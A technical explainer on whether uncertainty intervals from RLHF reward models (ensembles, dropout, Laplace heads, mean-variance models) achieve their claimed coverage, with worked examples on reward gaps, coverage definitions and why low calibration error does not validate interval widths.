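# Testing whether reward-model uncertainty estimates have correct coverage

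## Reward models and the uncertainty they report

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward, for how good the response is. Developers of language models train reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Once the reward model is trained, developers use its scores in place of human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer adjusts a language model (the policy) until its responses receive high rewards. In best-of-n sampling, the developer leaves the policy unchanged, generates n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward.

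A reward model learns from a limited number of human choices, so its scores can be wrong, and some reward models also estimate how far off a score might be. The score and the error estimate together give an interval, for example that one response beats another by between 0.3 and 1.4. The interval is useful only if the true value falls inside it about as often as claimed. This is hard to check, largely because nobody observes the true reward.

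### From choices to rewards

To collect training data, a developer generates two responses to the same prompt, shows them to a person and records which one the person prefers. These data sets contain tens of thousands of comparisons. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used a training set of about 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

Nobody in this process writes down a reward. The link between rewards and choices is an assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B), it sets

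P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives A a 0.50 probability of being chosen, a gap of 0.85 gives about 0.70, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Suppose the current gap, r(A) − r(B), is 0.85. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36, and its gradient raises the gap with magnitude 0.30. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −ln 0.30, or about 1.2, and its gradient lowers the gap with magnitude 0.70. These effects cancel when 70% of the labels favour A, so with many labels on one pair, training would settle on the gap whose probability matches the observed frequency. With only one label on a pair, the network has to generalise from similar pairs, and most of the doubt about its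 rewards comes from how well it does this.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the loss, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A single reward therefore has no natural zero, which complicates putting an interval around it.

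### Noisy labels and doubtful rewards

Statisticians commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data, which remains however much data one collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Preference data contain plenty of aleatoric uncertainty. Typical agreement between human annotators is 60–75%, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023).

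The Bradley–Terry assumption separates label noise from uncertainty about the reward. It treats the true reward gap between A and B as a fixed number and a person's choice as a coin flip whose bias depends on that gap, so all the label noise comes from the flip. More labels don't make the flips less random, but they do make the estimate of the bias more precise. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, states that if the reward is deterministic and all the noise is in the labels, any remaining uncertainty about the reward is epistemic.

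Suppose two equally plausible reward models give A a 60% and an 80% chance of winning. The average prediction is 70%, so the variance of the label is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Of that, 0.01 is the variance between the two models' predictions (epistemic), which more data can eliminate. The other 0.20 is the label's variance under each model, averaged over the two (aleatoric). The aleatoric part is twenty times larger, even though most people would call a 20-point disagreement between the models substantial.

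*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. If half the annotators like long answers and half like short ones, their disagreement is noise for a reward model that receives only the text. If the model also receives each annotator's identity, it could learn to predict part of that disagreement.

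Some researchers reject the fixed reward altogether. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, argue that preferences vary between people, and within one person with mood and context, so that the reward itself is random. Their network outputs the mean and the standard deviation of a normal distribution over rewards. In the version that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study, the probability that A wins is

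Φ( (m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ),

where m is the mean, s the standard deviation and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The s in these mean-variance reward models is aleatoric. An interval built from it describes where people's valuations of a response scatter, and infinite data would not shrink it to a point. It answers a different question from an interval for a fixed true reward.

It also has a scaling problem, as Fang and colleagues prove. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine whether a standard deviation is 1 or 10. They address this by adding two labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a lower and a higher threshold. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds them with probabilities 84% and 50%, the mean must be 1 and the standard deviation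 about 1, since 84% of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below its mean. In their experiments, the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the scale is only as meaningful as those sources.

Lou and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by training on numerical ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, which come with a scale. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) still uses comparisons and the Bradley–Terry sigmoid. Its training tends to lower the variance on pairs that the model orders correctly and raise it on pairs that it gets wrong. However, a wrong prediction can come from a noisy label or from a gap in what the model has learned, and a single variance per response does not separate the two.

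### How the methods build an interval

Most methods that aim at the epistemic part share one form, which *RewardUQ* writes as

reward ± β × u,

where u is some estimate of the spread and β is a positive multiplier. Coverage is the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value (which cases one should count is a question of its own). The nominal level is the coverage that an interval's maker claims for it, for example 90%.

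An ensemble method estimates u by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. Suppose five models put the gap between A and B at 0.50, 0.70, 0.85, 1.00 and 1.20. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation, which is the ensemble spread, is 0.27. With β = 2, the interval runs from 0.31 to 1.39, which corresponds to preference probabilities of 0.58 to 0.80. *RewardUQ* computes the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squares by the number of models minus one, whereas *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides by the number of models. Dividing by the number of models would make the interval in this example about a tenth narrower.

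The members of an ensemble can differ in random seed, training data or pretraining. Coste and colleagues trained five full reward models on identical data and changed only the random seed, which affects the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Gleave and Irving also varied the data by giving a random half of the comparisons double weight for each member and the rest none. In both studies, all the members started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues instead pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each of them five times. Ensembles with different pretraining were more diverse, but sometimes all their members still gave a high score to a bad answer, such as a wordy reply that never addressed the question. Because the ensemble spread measures only disagreement, it does not reflect mistakes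 that all the members share.

Training several full models takes a lot of compute, so many researchers vary only a small part. Some freeze a pretrained network and train several small "heads" on top, each of which turns the network's internal summary of the text (its embedding) into a reward. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) describes such a design, and *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads of two layers each. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses three linear heads on a shared network. In the first two designs, the loss includes a term that pulls each head towards its own random starting weights. The heads still converge where the data are informative, but stay near their different starting points and disagree where the data are not. This is desirable, but the width of the resulting interval depends on the strength of the pull and the spread of the starting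 points, neither of which comes from the preference data.

An ensemble of low-rank adapters (LoRA) is a middle option between an ensemble of full models and one of small heads. The developer freezes the network's weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, which together often have less than 1% of the original matrix's parameters. The LoRA ensemble in *RewardUQ* has eight adapters. Zhai and colleagues found that plain LoRA ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates and attributed this to the members being too similar. They added a term to the training loss that favours adapters pointing in different directions. This term increases the spread of the members' scores but does not by itself ensure that the spread is the right size.

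Dropout sampling needs only one trained model. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's internal units, normally only during training. In dropout sampling, developers keep it on after training, score the same response many times with different units switched off, and use the standard deviation of the scores as the uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* draws 20 such samples from a language model trained directly on comparisons, and calculates the reward from how much more likely the response is under the trained model than under the original model. The share of units switched off, between 1% and 10% in that study, also affects the width of the uncertainty interval.

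The Laplace approximation also starts from a single model, but it estimates uncertainty from the curvature of the loss instead of by sampling. In its simplest form, the reward is a weighted sum of the features in the embedding z, r = θ·z. The developer assumes a normal prior on the weights θ with variance 1/λ, finds the weights that fit best, and measures how sharply the loss curves around them. A sharp curve means that small changes in the weights make the fit much worse. The method then approximates the posterior as a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the curvature matrix H, so the posterior width of a reward is √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

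Suppose there is one feature, λ is 1, and the training set holds 100 pairs whose responses differ by 1 on that feature. If the fitted weight is 0.85, each pair has 70–30 odds and adds 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 to the curvature. With the prior, the total curvature is 22, so the posterior width of the gap is 1/√22, or about 0.21. With 400 pairs, it would be 0.11. To save computation, *RewardUQ* follows an earlier method by Das and colleagues and omits the factor of 0.21, so each pair adds 1. With 100 pairs, that raises the curvature to 101 and reduces the width to 0.10, less than half its previous value, though the data and fitted reward are the same. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) apply the weighted calculation to LoRA weights instead of a linear head, replacing z with the gradient of the reward.

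If the errors were normally distributed and u were their true standard deviation, a multiplier of β = 1.64 would give the interval a nominal level of 90%, and β = 2 about 95%. *RewardUQ* sets β to 2 for small heads and dropout and to 0.5 for the Laplace head. Under the same assumptions, β = 0.5 would give a nominal level of 38%. It is probably better to treat these multipliers as practical settings than as claims about coverage, but then the interval has no nominal level until someone specifies one.

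Because the reward scale has no fixed zero, members of an ensemble can produce identical gaps between responses and still give one response very different rewards. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) compared ten identically trained reward models on a scale from 1 to 20. The median variance of the preferred response's reward ran from 3.81 to 5.14, depending on the kind of prompt, while the variance of the gap averaged 2.37 on chat prompts and 0.09 on reasoning prompts. If the errors in the two rewards were independent, the gap would vary more than a single reward, so the members must have shifted both rewards together. Eisenstein and colleagues counter this with a penalty that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero, and *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty. Even with the penalty, an interval for the gap should be calculated from the spread of the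 gap. *RewardUQ* instead bounds preference probabilities by subtracting the lower end of one reward's interval from the upper end of the other's. This turns two intervals of ±0.5 into a gap interval of ±1.0, where independent errors would justify about ±0.7 and shared shifts even less.

### What the intervals are for

Researchers mostly use these intervals to penalise uncertain rewards or to choose what to label. Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the ensemble variance from the mean reward, and Zhai and colleagues penalise the standard deviation, so that the policy gains little from responses that the ensemble members score differently. If the interval is too narrow around a response that the reward model scores too highly, the penalty is too small and training steers the policy towards that response. Intervals that are too wide penalise good but unusual answers too heavily. A developer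 can correct a uniform error by tuning the size of the penalty, but no single setting corrects widths that are too small for some responses and too large for others. In labelling, the aim is to direct annotators to the comparisons that the reward model has learned least about. If the intervals are too narrow on unfamiliar text, it goes unlabelled, while overly wide intervals elsewhere send annotators back to comparisons that don't improve the model. Gleave and Irving requested labels for the pairs with the most variance between members, and did no better than with pairs picked at random. They suspected that their members, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, were too similar for the differences between their scores to be very informative.

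## What it means for an interval to contain the true reward at the stated rate

To check coverage, a tester counts how many intervals contain the true value. The tester first has to decide what counts as the true value, because comparisons don't determine the reward of a single response, and what to count over. "90% of the time" can refer to repeated training runs, a collection of comparisons or draws from a prior, and an interval can be right in one of these senses and badly wrong in another.

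### The true value is a gap

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on gaps between rewards, so no number of comparisons can show whether response A's reward is 2.0 or 102.0. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyzes such ambiguities in general for sequential decision problems. In its terms, a data source determines the reward "up to" a set of transformations if two reward functions produce the same data exactly when one of those transformations turns one function into the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, preference probabilities determine the reward up to an added constant for each prompt.

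An interval is testable only if its target stays the same when those constants change. The gap in reward between two responses to the same prompt meets this condition. A single response's reward does not, and neither does the gap between responses to different prompts, because their constants can differ. A developer can fix the constants by convention, for instance by setting the reward of a reference response to zero, but an interval for another response's reward is then an interval for the gap between that response and the reference.

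The size of the reward gap can be inferred from the labels only because annotators are inconsistent. If they always chose the better response, a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 10 would produce identical labels. Economists who model choices assume that a person adds random noise to the value of each option and picks the higher total. *The BCHOICE Procedure*, SAS's manual for a program that fits such models, explains that multiplying the values and the noise by the same constant changes no choice, so the model has to fix the size of the noise by convention. The logistic formula sets the variance of the noise on each option to π²/6, or about 1.6. The noise in the difference between two options then has a standard deviation of about 1.8, which sets the scale for every reward gap.

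The true gap therefore depends on who does the labelling. Suppose a second team of annotators values the two responses as the first team does, but makes choices with twice as much noise. A true gap of 1.0 becomes 0.5, and the preference for A drops from 73% to 62%. An interval from 0.8 to 1.2 contains the true gap for the first team but not for the second. The same problem arises when a tester takes the true rewards from a gold reward model whose scale differs from that of the model under test.

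### Spread of rewards against spread of gaps

Take an ensemble of three members that score the same two responses:

| | Reward of A | Reward of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Member 2 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| Member 3 | −1.0 | −2.1 | 1.1 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Spread | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, here 9.00 + 9.61 − 18.60 = 0.01. Nearly all the variation in the two quantities comes from the constants, which cancel in the subtraction.

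With a multiplier of 2, the gap interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2, which corresponds to a 69% to 77% probability of preferring A. *RewardUQ* starts from separate intervals, −4.0 to 8.0 for A and −5.2 to 7.2 for B, and subtracts each end of B's interval from the opposite end of A's. The resulting gap interval runs from −11.2 to 13.2, which is 61 times as wide and allows a preference probability anywhere from nearly 0 to nearly 1. It would contain the true gap almost every time, so it would pass a test that only checked whether coverage reached 90%.

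The penalty that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero could repair this if every pair summed to exactly zero. The members' scores would then be (0.50, −0.50), (0.45, −0.45) and (0.55, −0.55). Each reward would have a spread of 0.05, and subtracting opposite ends of the two intervals would give 0.8 to 1.2 again, because the errors in the two rewards would be equal and opposite. However, Eisenstein and colleagues give the penalty only a small weight, and it acts on training pairs. With three responses to one prompt, the three pairs can't all sum to zero unless every reward is zero.

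The full figures for the ten reward models in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* come from pairs of responses in RewardBench, a standard set of tests for reward models:

| Prompts | Variance of preferred response's reward: mean (median) | Variance of gap: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 (3.81) | 2.37 (1.38) |
| Safety | 5.56 (5.14) | 1.56 (0.85) |
| Hard chat | 4.95 (4.53) | 0.80 (0.24) |
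| Reasoning | 4.71 (4.44) | 0.09 (0.01) |

The variance of the reward is about the same for all four kinds of prompt, but the median variance of the gap differs by a factor of more than a hundred between chat and reasoning. Using the reward variance to measure uncertainty would therefore miss most of the differences between prompts. The means of the gap variance are also well above the medians, so a minority of pairs accounts for much of the disagreement.

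The ten models are linear heads on one frozen language model, although the paper describes them as independently trained. Each head computes a response's reward as a weighted sum of the entries in the same embedding, so for a given head, the reward gap between two responses depends only on the difference between their embeddings. If the embeddings are nearly identical, all the heads give almost the same gap, even if their weights differ widely. The tiny variance on reasoning prompts could therefore mean either that the heads have learned which answer is right or that the frozen model gives the two answers nearly identical embeddings.

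*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which analyses panels of models that judge responses, points out that putting all the judges on a common overall scale can still leave each with its own constant offset for each prompt, and that these offsets inflate the measured disagreement.

### What the 90% is an average over

Let c be a comparison (a prompt and two responses), Δ(c) its true gap, D a training set, and I(c, D) the interval that a method produces for c after training on D.

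Coverage over training sets keeps the comparison fixed and imagines collecting new training data and training again, many times. A 90% confidence interval satisfies

P( Δ(c) ∈ I(c, D) ) = 0.90, where D is random and c and Δ(c) are fixed.

Coverage over comparisons keeps one trained model and counts across m comparisons:

(1/m) × (number of comparisons cᵢ with Δ(cᵢ) ∈ I(cᵢ, D)) = 0.90, where D is fixed.

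Coverage over the prior treats the true gap itself as random. A 90% credible interval satisfies

P( Δ(c) ∈ I(c, D) | D ) = 0.90, where D is fixed and Δ(c) follows the posterior distribution.

A developer can check coverage averaged over the prior by repeatedly drawing a reward function from the prior, simulating labels from it and computing a 90% interval from those labels. If the posterior is computed correctly, about 90% of the intervals will contain the simulated true reward. This does not test coverage for real annotators, because their preferences were not drawn from the prior.

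*How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) gives a simple case in which intervals have perfect coverage over training sets but not over comparisons. In a version adapted to rewards, the reward depends on one feature, so every reward gap is an unknown weight times the difference in that feature. The true weight is 1.0. One training set gives a 90% interval for the weight of 0.51 to 1.19, which contains 1.0, so every gap interval contains its true value too. Another gives 1.05 to 1.73, and every gap interval misses. Over many training sets, the interval for each comparison contains the true gap 90% of the time, as it should. But for any one trained model, the intervals contain the true gap in either all comparisons or none.

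Sluijterman and colleagues call the linear model the most dependent case imaginable. A neural network has many weights, so its errors on different comparisons are less tightly linked, but they are still linked. Ten thousand test comparisons scored by one reward model therefore give less information about the method than ten thousand independent trials would.

Smoothing splines are flexible curves that statisticians fit to noisy points with a penalty on wiggliness. Grace Wahba proposed Bayesian intervals for these curves and found in simulations that about 95% of her 95% intervals contained the true curve, even though she had not drawn the curves from the prior. She conjectured that the average posterior variance is close to the average squared error. In *The Average Posterior Variance of a Smoothing Spline and a Consistent Estimate*, Nychka proved that her estimate of this variance converges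 to a quantity proportional to the expected average squared error.

This helps only on average, because the penalty flattens peaks and fills in troughs. Suppose the estimate has a random error with standard deviation 1 everywhere, and is also 1.5 too low on the fifth of the curve near its peaks. The average squared error is 1 + 0.2 × 2.25 = 1.45, so a 90% interval based on it extends 1.64 × √1.45, or about 1.98, to each side. Over repeated data sets, such intervals contain the true value 95% of the time away from the peaks and 68% of the time near them. Averaged over the curve, the coverage is 90%. The extra width makes up for the bias on average, but it is the same everywhere, so the intervals are wider than necessary away from the peaks and too narrow near them.

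*Local and global asymptotic inference in smoothing spline models* (2012) derives intervals that are valid at each point and finds that Wahba's and Nychka's Bayesian intervals are 15.4% and 6.1% wider in large samples. The Bayesian intervals can thus be wider than necessary in most places and still be unreliable at peaks. *Inference for penalized spline regression* (2017) deals with the bias more directly. In its 1,000 simulated data sets, coverage was worst with the full penalty and best with none, though a weaker penalty makes the interval wider and more wiggly. Reward models also have penalties and priors that pull their estimates towards a default, so their largest errors may well occur on unusual comparisons in the same way.

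Coverage over the prior can hold when coverage at a given comparison fails. Let the prior for a gap be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the labels provide an estimate of the gap whose error is also normal with standard deviation 1. The posterior mean is half the estimate, the posterior width is 0.71, and the 90% credible interval extends 1.16 to each side. Over repeated labelling, its coverage depends on the true gap:

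| True gap | Coverage of the 90% credible interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 25% |

Averaged over gaps drawn from the prior, the coverage is exactly 90%. If the real gaps vary twice as much as those drawn from the prior, coverage over many comparisons falls to 70%, even though the posterior is calculated correctly. In the Laplace method, the developer chooses the prior's variance, so it is easy to introduce this mismatch by accident.

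An ensemble doesn't necessarily match any of these averages. Sluijterman and colleagues use a bootstrap, which trains each network on a fresh resample of the data to approximate coverage over training sets. Members that differ only in random seed all learn from the same labels, so their spread omits the variation that a different draw of labels would cause. This is a reason to expect their intervals to be too narrow.

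### Right on average and wrong on long responses

Suppose 90% of a reward model's intervals contain the true gap. Four-fifths of the test comparisons involve short responses, where coverage is 98%, and one-fifth involve long ones, where it is 58%. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%, but the intervals are too wide for short responses and much too narrow for long ones.

Statisticians call the 90% figure marginal coverage, and coverage for a particular kind of case conditional coverage. Sesia and Romano (2021), in *Conformal Prediction using Conditional Histograms*, state both for intervals that predict a new observation. In the notation above, the versions for reward gaps are

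marginal: P( Δ(c) ∈ I(c, D) ) ≥ 0.90, with both c and D random;

conditional: P( Δ(c) ∈ I(c, D) | c ) ≥ 0.90, for every c.

Conditional coverage, taken literally, requires the interval for every comparison to contain the true gap at the stated rate over repeated draws of the training set. With one trained model and one comparison, the interval either contains the true gap or doesn't, so there is no rate to measure. A tester with a single model can only measure coverage within groups of comparisons, such as those with long responses or questions about code, and each group must be large enough to estimate a rate. Sesia and Romano note that no method can guarantee conditional coverage from a finite sample, and the usual guarantee of conformal prediction is marginal.

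Marginal coverage also depends on the mix of cases. If half the comparisons involved long responses, the same intervals would have 78% coverage. A policy that learns to write longer answers could cause that shift by itself.

Sluijterman and colleagues propose a score that penalises uneven coverage. They simulate many training sets, estimate the coverage at each test input, and average the squared difference between that coverage and the nominal level. They call this a Brier score, a name more often used for the squared error of a probability forecast. If coverage is constant within each group in the example above, the score is 0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.32² = 0.026. A method with 86% coverage everywhere would have a far better score, 0.0016, despite its worse marginal coverage.

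In one such case, they simulated data whose noise grew away from the centre, then built 90% intervals for noisy observations using a bootstrap and dropout, both of which assumed constant noise. Average coverage was 86% for the bootstrap and 83% for dropout, so the bootstrap would do better on a test of average coverage. Dropout did better on squared distance, scoring 0.005 against the bootstrap's 0.011. Its coverage was about seven points too low everywhere, which accounts for nearly all of its score, whereas the bootstrap's coverage was too high at some inputs and too low at others. A uniform shortfall is also much easier to correct, since one larger multiplier may be enough.

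### The latent reward and the next rating

So far the target has been the reward gap itself, a latent quantity that annotators' choices only hint at. An interval can also aim at the next observation. Suppose annotators rate responses on a ten-point scale. A response's average rating over the whole population of annotators is a fixed number, and a confidence interval aims at that number. A prediction interval aims at the score that the next annotator will give, so it has to include the noise in individual ratings:

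half-width of the 90% confidence interval = 1.64 × u
half-width of the 90% prediction interval = 1.64 × √(u² + s²),

where u is the epistemic standard deviation and s the standard deviation of individual ratings.

With u = 0.3 and s = 1.5, the confidence interval has a half-width of about 0.5 and the prediction interval about 2.5. If the reward model's u is too low and the correct value is 0.9, the confidence interval contains the true average only 42% of the time. The prediction interval still contains the next rating 85% of the time, because most of its width comes from rating noise. A tester who had only ratings would see a small shortfall in coverage and might attribute it to a small error in s.

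Sluijterman and colleagues produced this effect with data modelled on Boston house prices. They fitted a model to the real prices, treated its predictions as the true values, and simulated new prices by adding noise to them. They then computed 80% prediction and confidence intervals with the bootstrap and with dropout. For both methods, the prediction intervals contained somewhat more than 80% of the new prices in most simulations. The bootstrap confidence intervals contained the true values too rarely, while the dropout confidence intervals contained them too often and were more than twice as wide (0.88 against 0.38).

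A comparison gives the tester even less information than a rating, because each observation is only "A" or "B". If A wins 70% of the time, the only 90% prediction set is the one that contains both answers. That set is the same whether the reward model estimates the reward gap to within 0.01 or 0.5.

### When the model cannot express the true reward

This assumes that some setting of the reward model's weights would reproduce the true gaps. Sluijterman and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty about which available function is best and uncertainty about whether the true function is among them. They set the second kind aside, arguing that neural networks can approximate nearly any function. That argument is less convincing for a small head on a frozen embedding. If the embedding does not record whether a quotation is genuine, no head can learn to reward honesty about quotations,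 however many labels it is trained on.

People's preferences may also fail to fit any Bradley–Terry reward. Suppose annotators choose A over B, B over C and A over C, each 70% of the time. A reward gap of 0.85 within each of the first two pairs matches those preferences, but it makes the gap between A and C 1.69, which implies an 84% preference for A. The best-fitting gap between A and B is 0.58 if the three pairs are equally common in the data and 0.85 if C hardly ever appears, even though annotators' preference between A and B is the same in both cases. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences, the best-fitting one depends on how often each response is sampled.

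Each kind of coverage then fails differently. With equal sampling, a confidence interval for the gap between A and B shrinks around 0.58 as the data grows. If the tester takes 0.85 as the true gap, because it matches the 70% preference, coverage over training sets falls towards zero. The interval may still cover 0.58 at the nominal rate, provided that its width does not rely on the model being correct, but 0.58 depends on the data mix as much as on the two responses.

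A developer can still achieve the stated coverage over comparisons by widening all the intervals until 90% of them contain the true gap. The extra width compensates for bias, as it does with splines, but coverage stays poor where the bias is largest. The ensemble spread is little help in detecting this bias because the members share the limitation. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that the ensemble's scores can't reveal a shared error that varies between responses without outside evidence or further assumptions. If the three members in the earlier table had a shared error in the gap with a standard deviation of 0.5, and individual errors of 0.1, an interval of ±1.64 times their spread would contain the true gap only about a quarter of the time.

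A credible interval still has a 90% posterior probability even when the prior rules out the true reward function. The simulation check would not reveal this problem because it draws its true rewards from the prior, so it tests the model only on rewards that the model can represent.

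## Why calibrated preference probabilities do not show that the widths are right

We can use held-out labels to check predicted preference probabilities, even though we can't observe true reward gaps. If a reward model gives the first response a 70% chance in many comparisons, annotators should choose it in about 70% of them. This agreement is called preference calibration, and papers on reward-model uncertainty often report it as evidence that their uncertainty estimates are good. But it only concerns the predicted probabilities, so the intervals for reward gaps can be far too narrow or far too wide without affecting it.

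### Expected calibration error and the reliability diagram

To measure preference calibration, a tester takes comparisons that were not in the training data and computes a predicted probability for each. The tester sorts the predictions into bins, for example 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, then compares the average prediction in each bin with how often annotators made the predicted choice. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the average prediction, so the points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

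ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |f_b − p_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, n is the total, f_b is the observed frequency and p_b is the average prediction.

Take 1,000 comparisons, and for each one consider the response that the reward model favours:

| Average prediction | Comparisons | Annotators chose the favoured response | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 400 | 54% | 0.004 |
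| 0.70 | 400 | 66% | 0.016 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 80% | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.040, and the model is overconfident, mostly in its strongest predictions.

Preference data sets usually store the chosen response first. If a tester keeps that order and computes the probability that the first response wins, the observed frequency is 100% in every bin, and a perfectly calibrated model can look miscalibrated. Suppose such a model predicts 70% for one response in every pair, and annotators choose that response 70% of the time. In the stored order, its prediction for the first response is 0.70 in 70% of the pairs and 0.30 in the rest, so the ECE is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

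*RewardUQ* avoids this by entering each pair twice, once in each order and with opposite labels. The 0.70 bin then holds 70 wins for every 30 losses, the 0.30 bin holds the reverse, and the ECE is zero. The reliability diagram becomes symmetric about its centre, so considering only the favoured response, as in the table, gives the same ECE. An overconfident model produces a line flatter than the diagonal, and an underconfident one produces an S-shaped curve.

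Even a perfectly calibrated model rarely has a measured ECE of zero. With 100 comparisons in a bin and a true frequency of 70%, the observed frequency typically differs from 70% by about 4 points by chance. Entering each pair twice doesn't reduce this noise, since the second copy contains no new information.

A model can have a low ECE without being useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which studies reward models that score the intermediate steps of a solution, notes that a predictor can get a binned calibration error of zero by always predicting the data set's average. When each preference is entered in both orders, that average is 0.5, so a reward model that gives every response a reward of zero has a perfect ECE because it predicts 0.5 for every pair.

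### Different widths with the same scores

An ensemble makes several predictions for each comparison, but ECE uses a single probability that combines them. Some researchers average the members' probabilities, while others average their rewards and convert the average gap between the two responses into a probability. Two other common scores, accuracy and log loss, also use this combined probability. Accuracy depends on whether the probability is above or below 0.5, and log loss is the cross-entropy loss from training, calculated on held-out comparisons.

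Here are two ensembles of three members each, scoring the same comparison:

| Members' probabilities | Average probability | Ensemble spread of the gap | Gap interval (±2 spreads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.75 to 0.94 |
| 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.11 | −1.20 to 3.23 |

One interval is 23 times as wide as the other. If the same thing happened on every comparison, the two ensembles would have identical ECE, accuracy and log loss on any set of labels, as long as the tester averages probabilities.

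If the tester averages rewards instead, the spread has no effect on the scores. Averaging probabilities gives the spread some effect, because uncertainty about the gap pulls the average towards 0.5. A normal posterior with mean 2 and width 1 gives an average probability of 0.84, whereas a gap of exactly 2 gives 0.88. Widening every posterior while keeping its mean would therefore change the ECE. But a gap of exactly 1.69 also gives 0.84, so the tester cannot use these scores to distinguish a moderate gap known exactly from a larger one known only roughly. Scoring several comparisons jointly can separate some of these cases, which is the idea behind the joint log score.

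### A calibrated model whose intervals always miss

Suppose that in every comparison, response A contains a quotation and response B does not. In half the comparisons the quotation is genuine, and annotators prefer A 90% of the time. In the other half it is invented, and they prefer A 50% of the time. The reward model is an ensemble of small heads on a frozen embedding that doesn't record whether a quotation is genuine. With plenty of data, every head learns the average, 0.70.

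| | Invented quotation | Genuine quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons | 50% | 50% |
| True probability that A wins | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| True reward gap | 0 | 2.20 |
| Every member's probability | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Every member's gap | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Ensemble spread | 0 | 0 |

Annotators choose A in 70% of all comparisons, exactly as predicted, so the ECE is zero. The ensemble spread is also zero, so every interval is the single point 0.85, whatever the multiplier. The true gap is never 0.85, so coverage is 0%.

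The interval would have to extend at least 0.85 to each side to contain the truth in the invented half, and at least 1.35 to contain it in both halves. A width of 1.35 to each side corresponds to preference probabilities from 0.38 to 0.90.

The example is extreme, but the same problem arises whenever a model groups together comparisons with different true probabilities. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) defines a calibrated predictor as one that returns the average true probability over some grouping of the inputs. Any grouping qualifies, so a predictor can ignore part of the input and remain calibrated. Statisticians call the resulting error the grouping loss. It raises the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. The model in the example scores 0.21. A model that predicted the true probabilities would score 0.17, and the remaining 0.04 is grouping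 loss. A tester with one label per comparison can measure only the total of 0.21 and can't tell how much of it comes from annotators' randomness.

*Beyond calibration* (2022) shows how to estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss, and finds this loss in pretrained vision and language networks, notably when the test data differ from the training data. *Experts Don't Cheat* notes that an upper bound is harder to get, because there may always be another distinction that the model doesn't make and the tester hasn't thought of.

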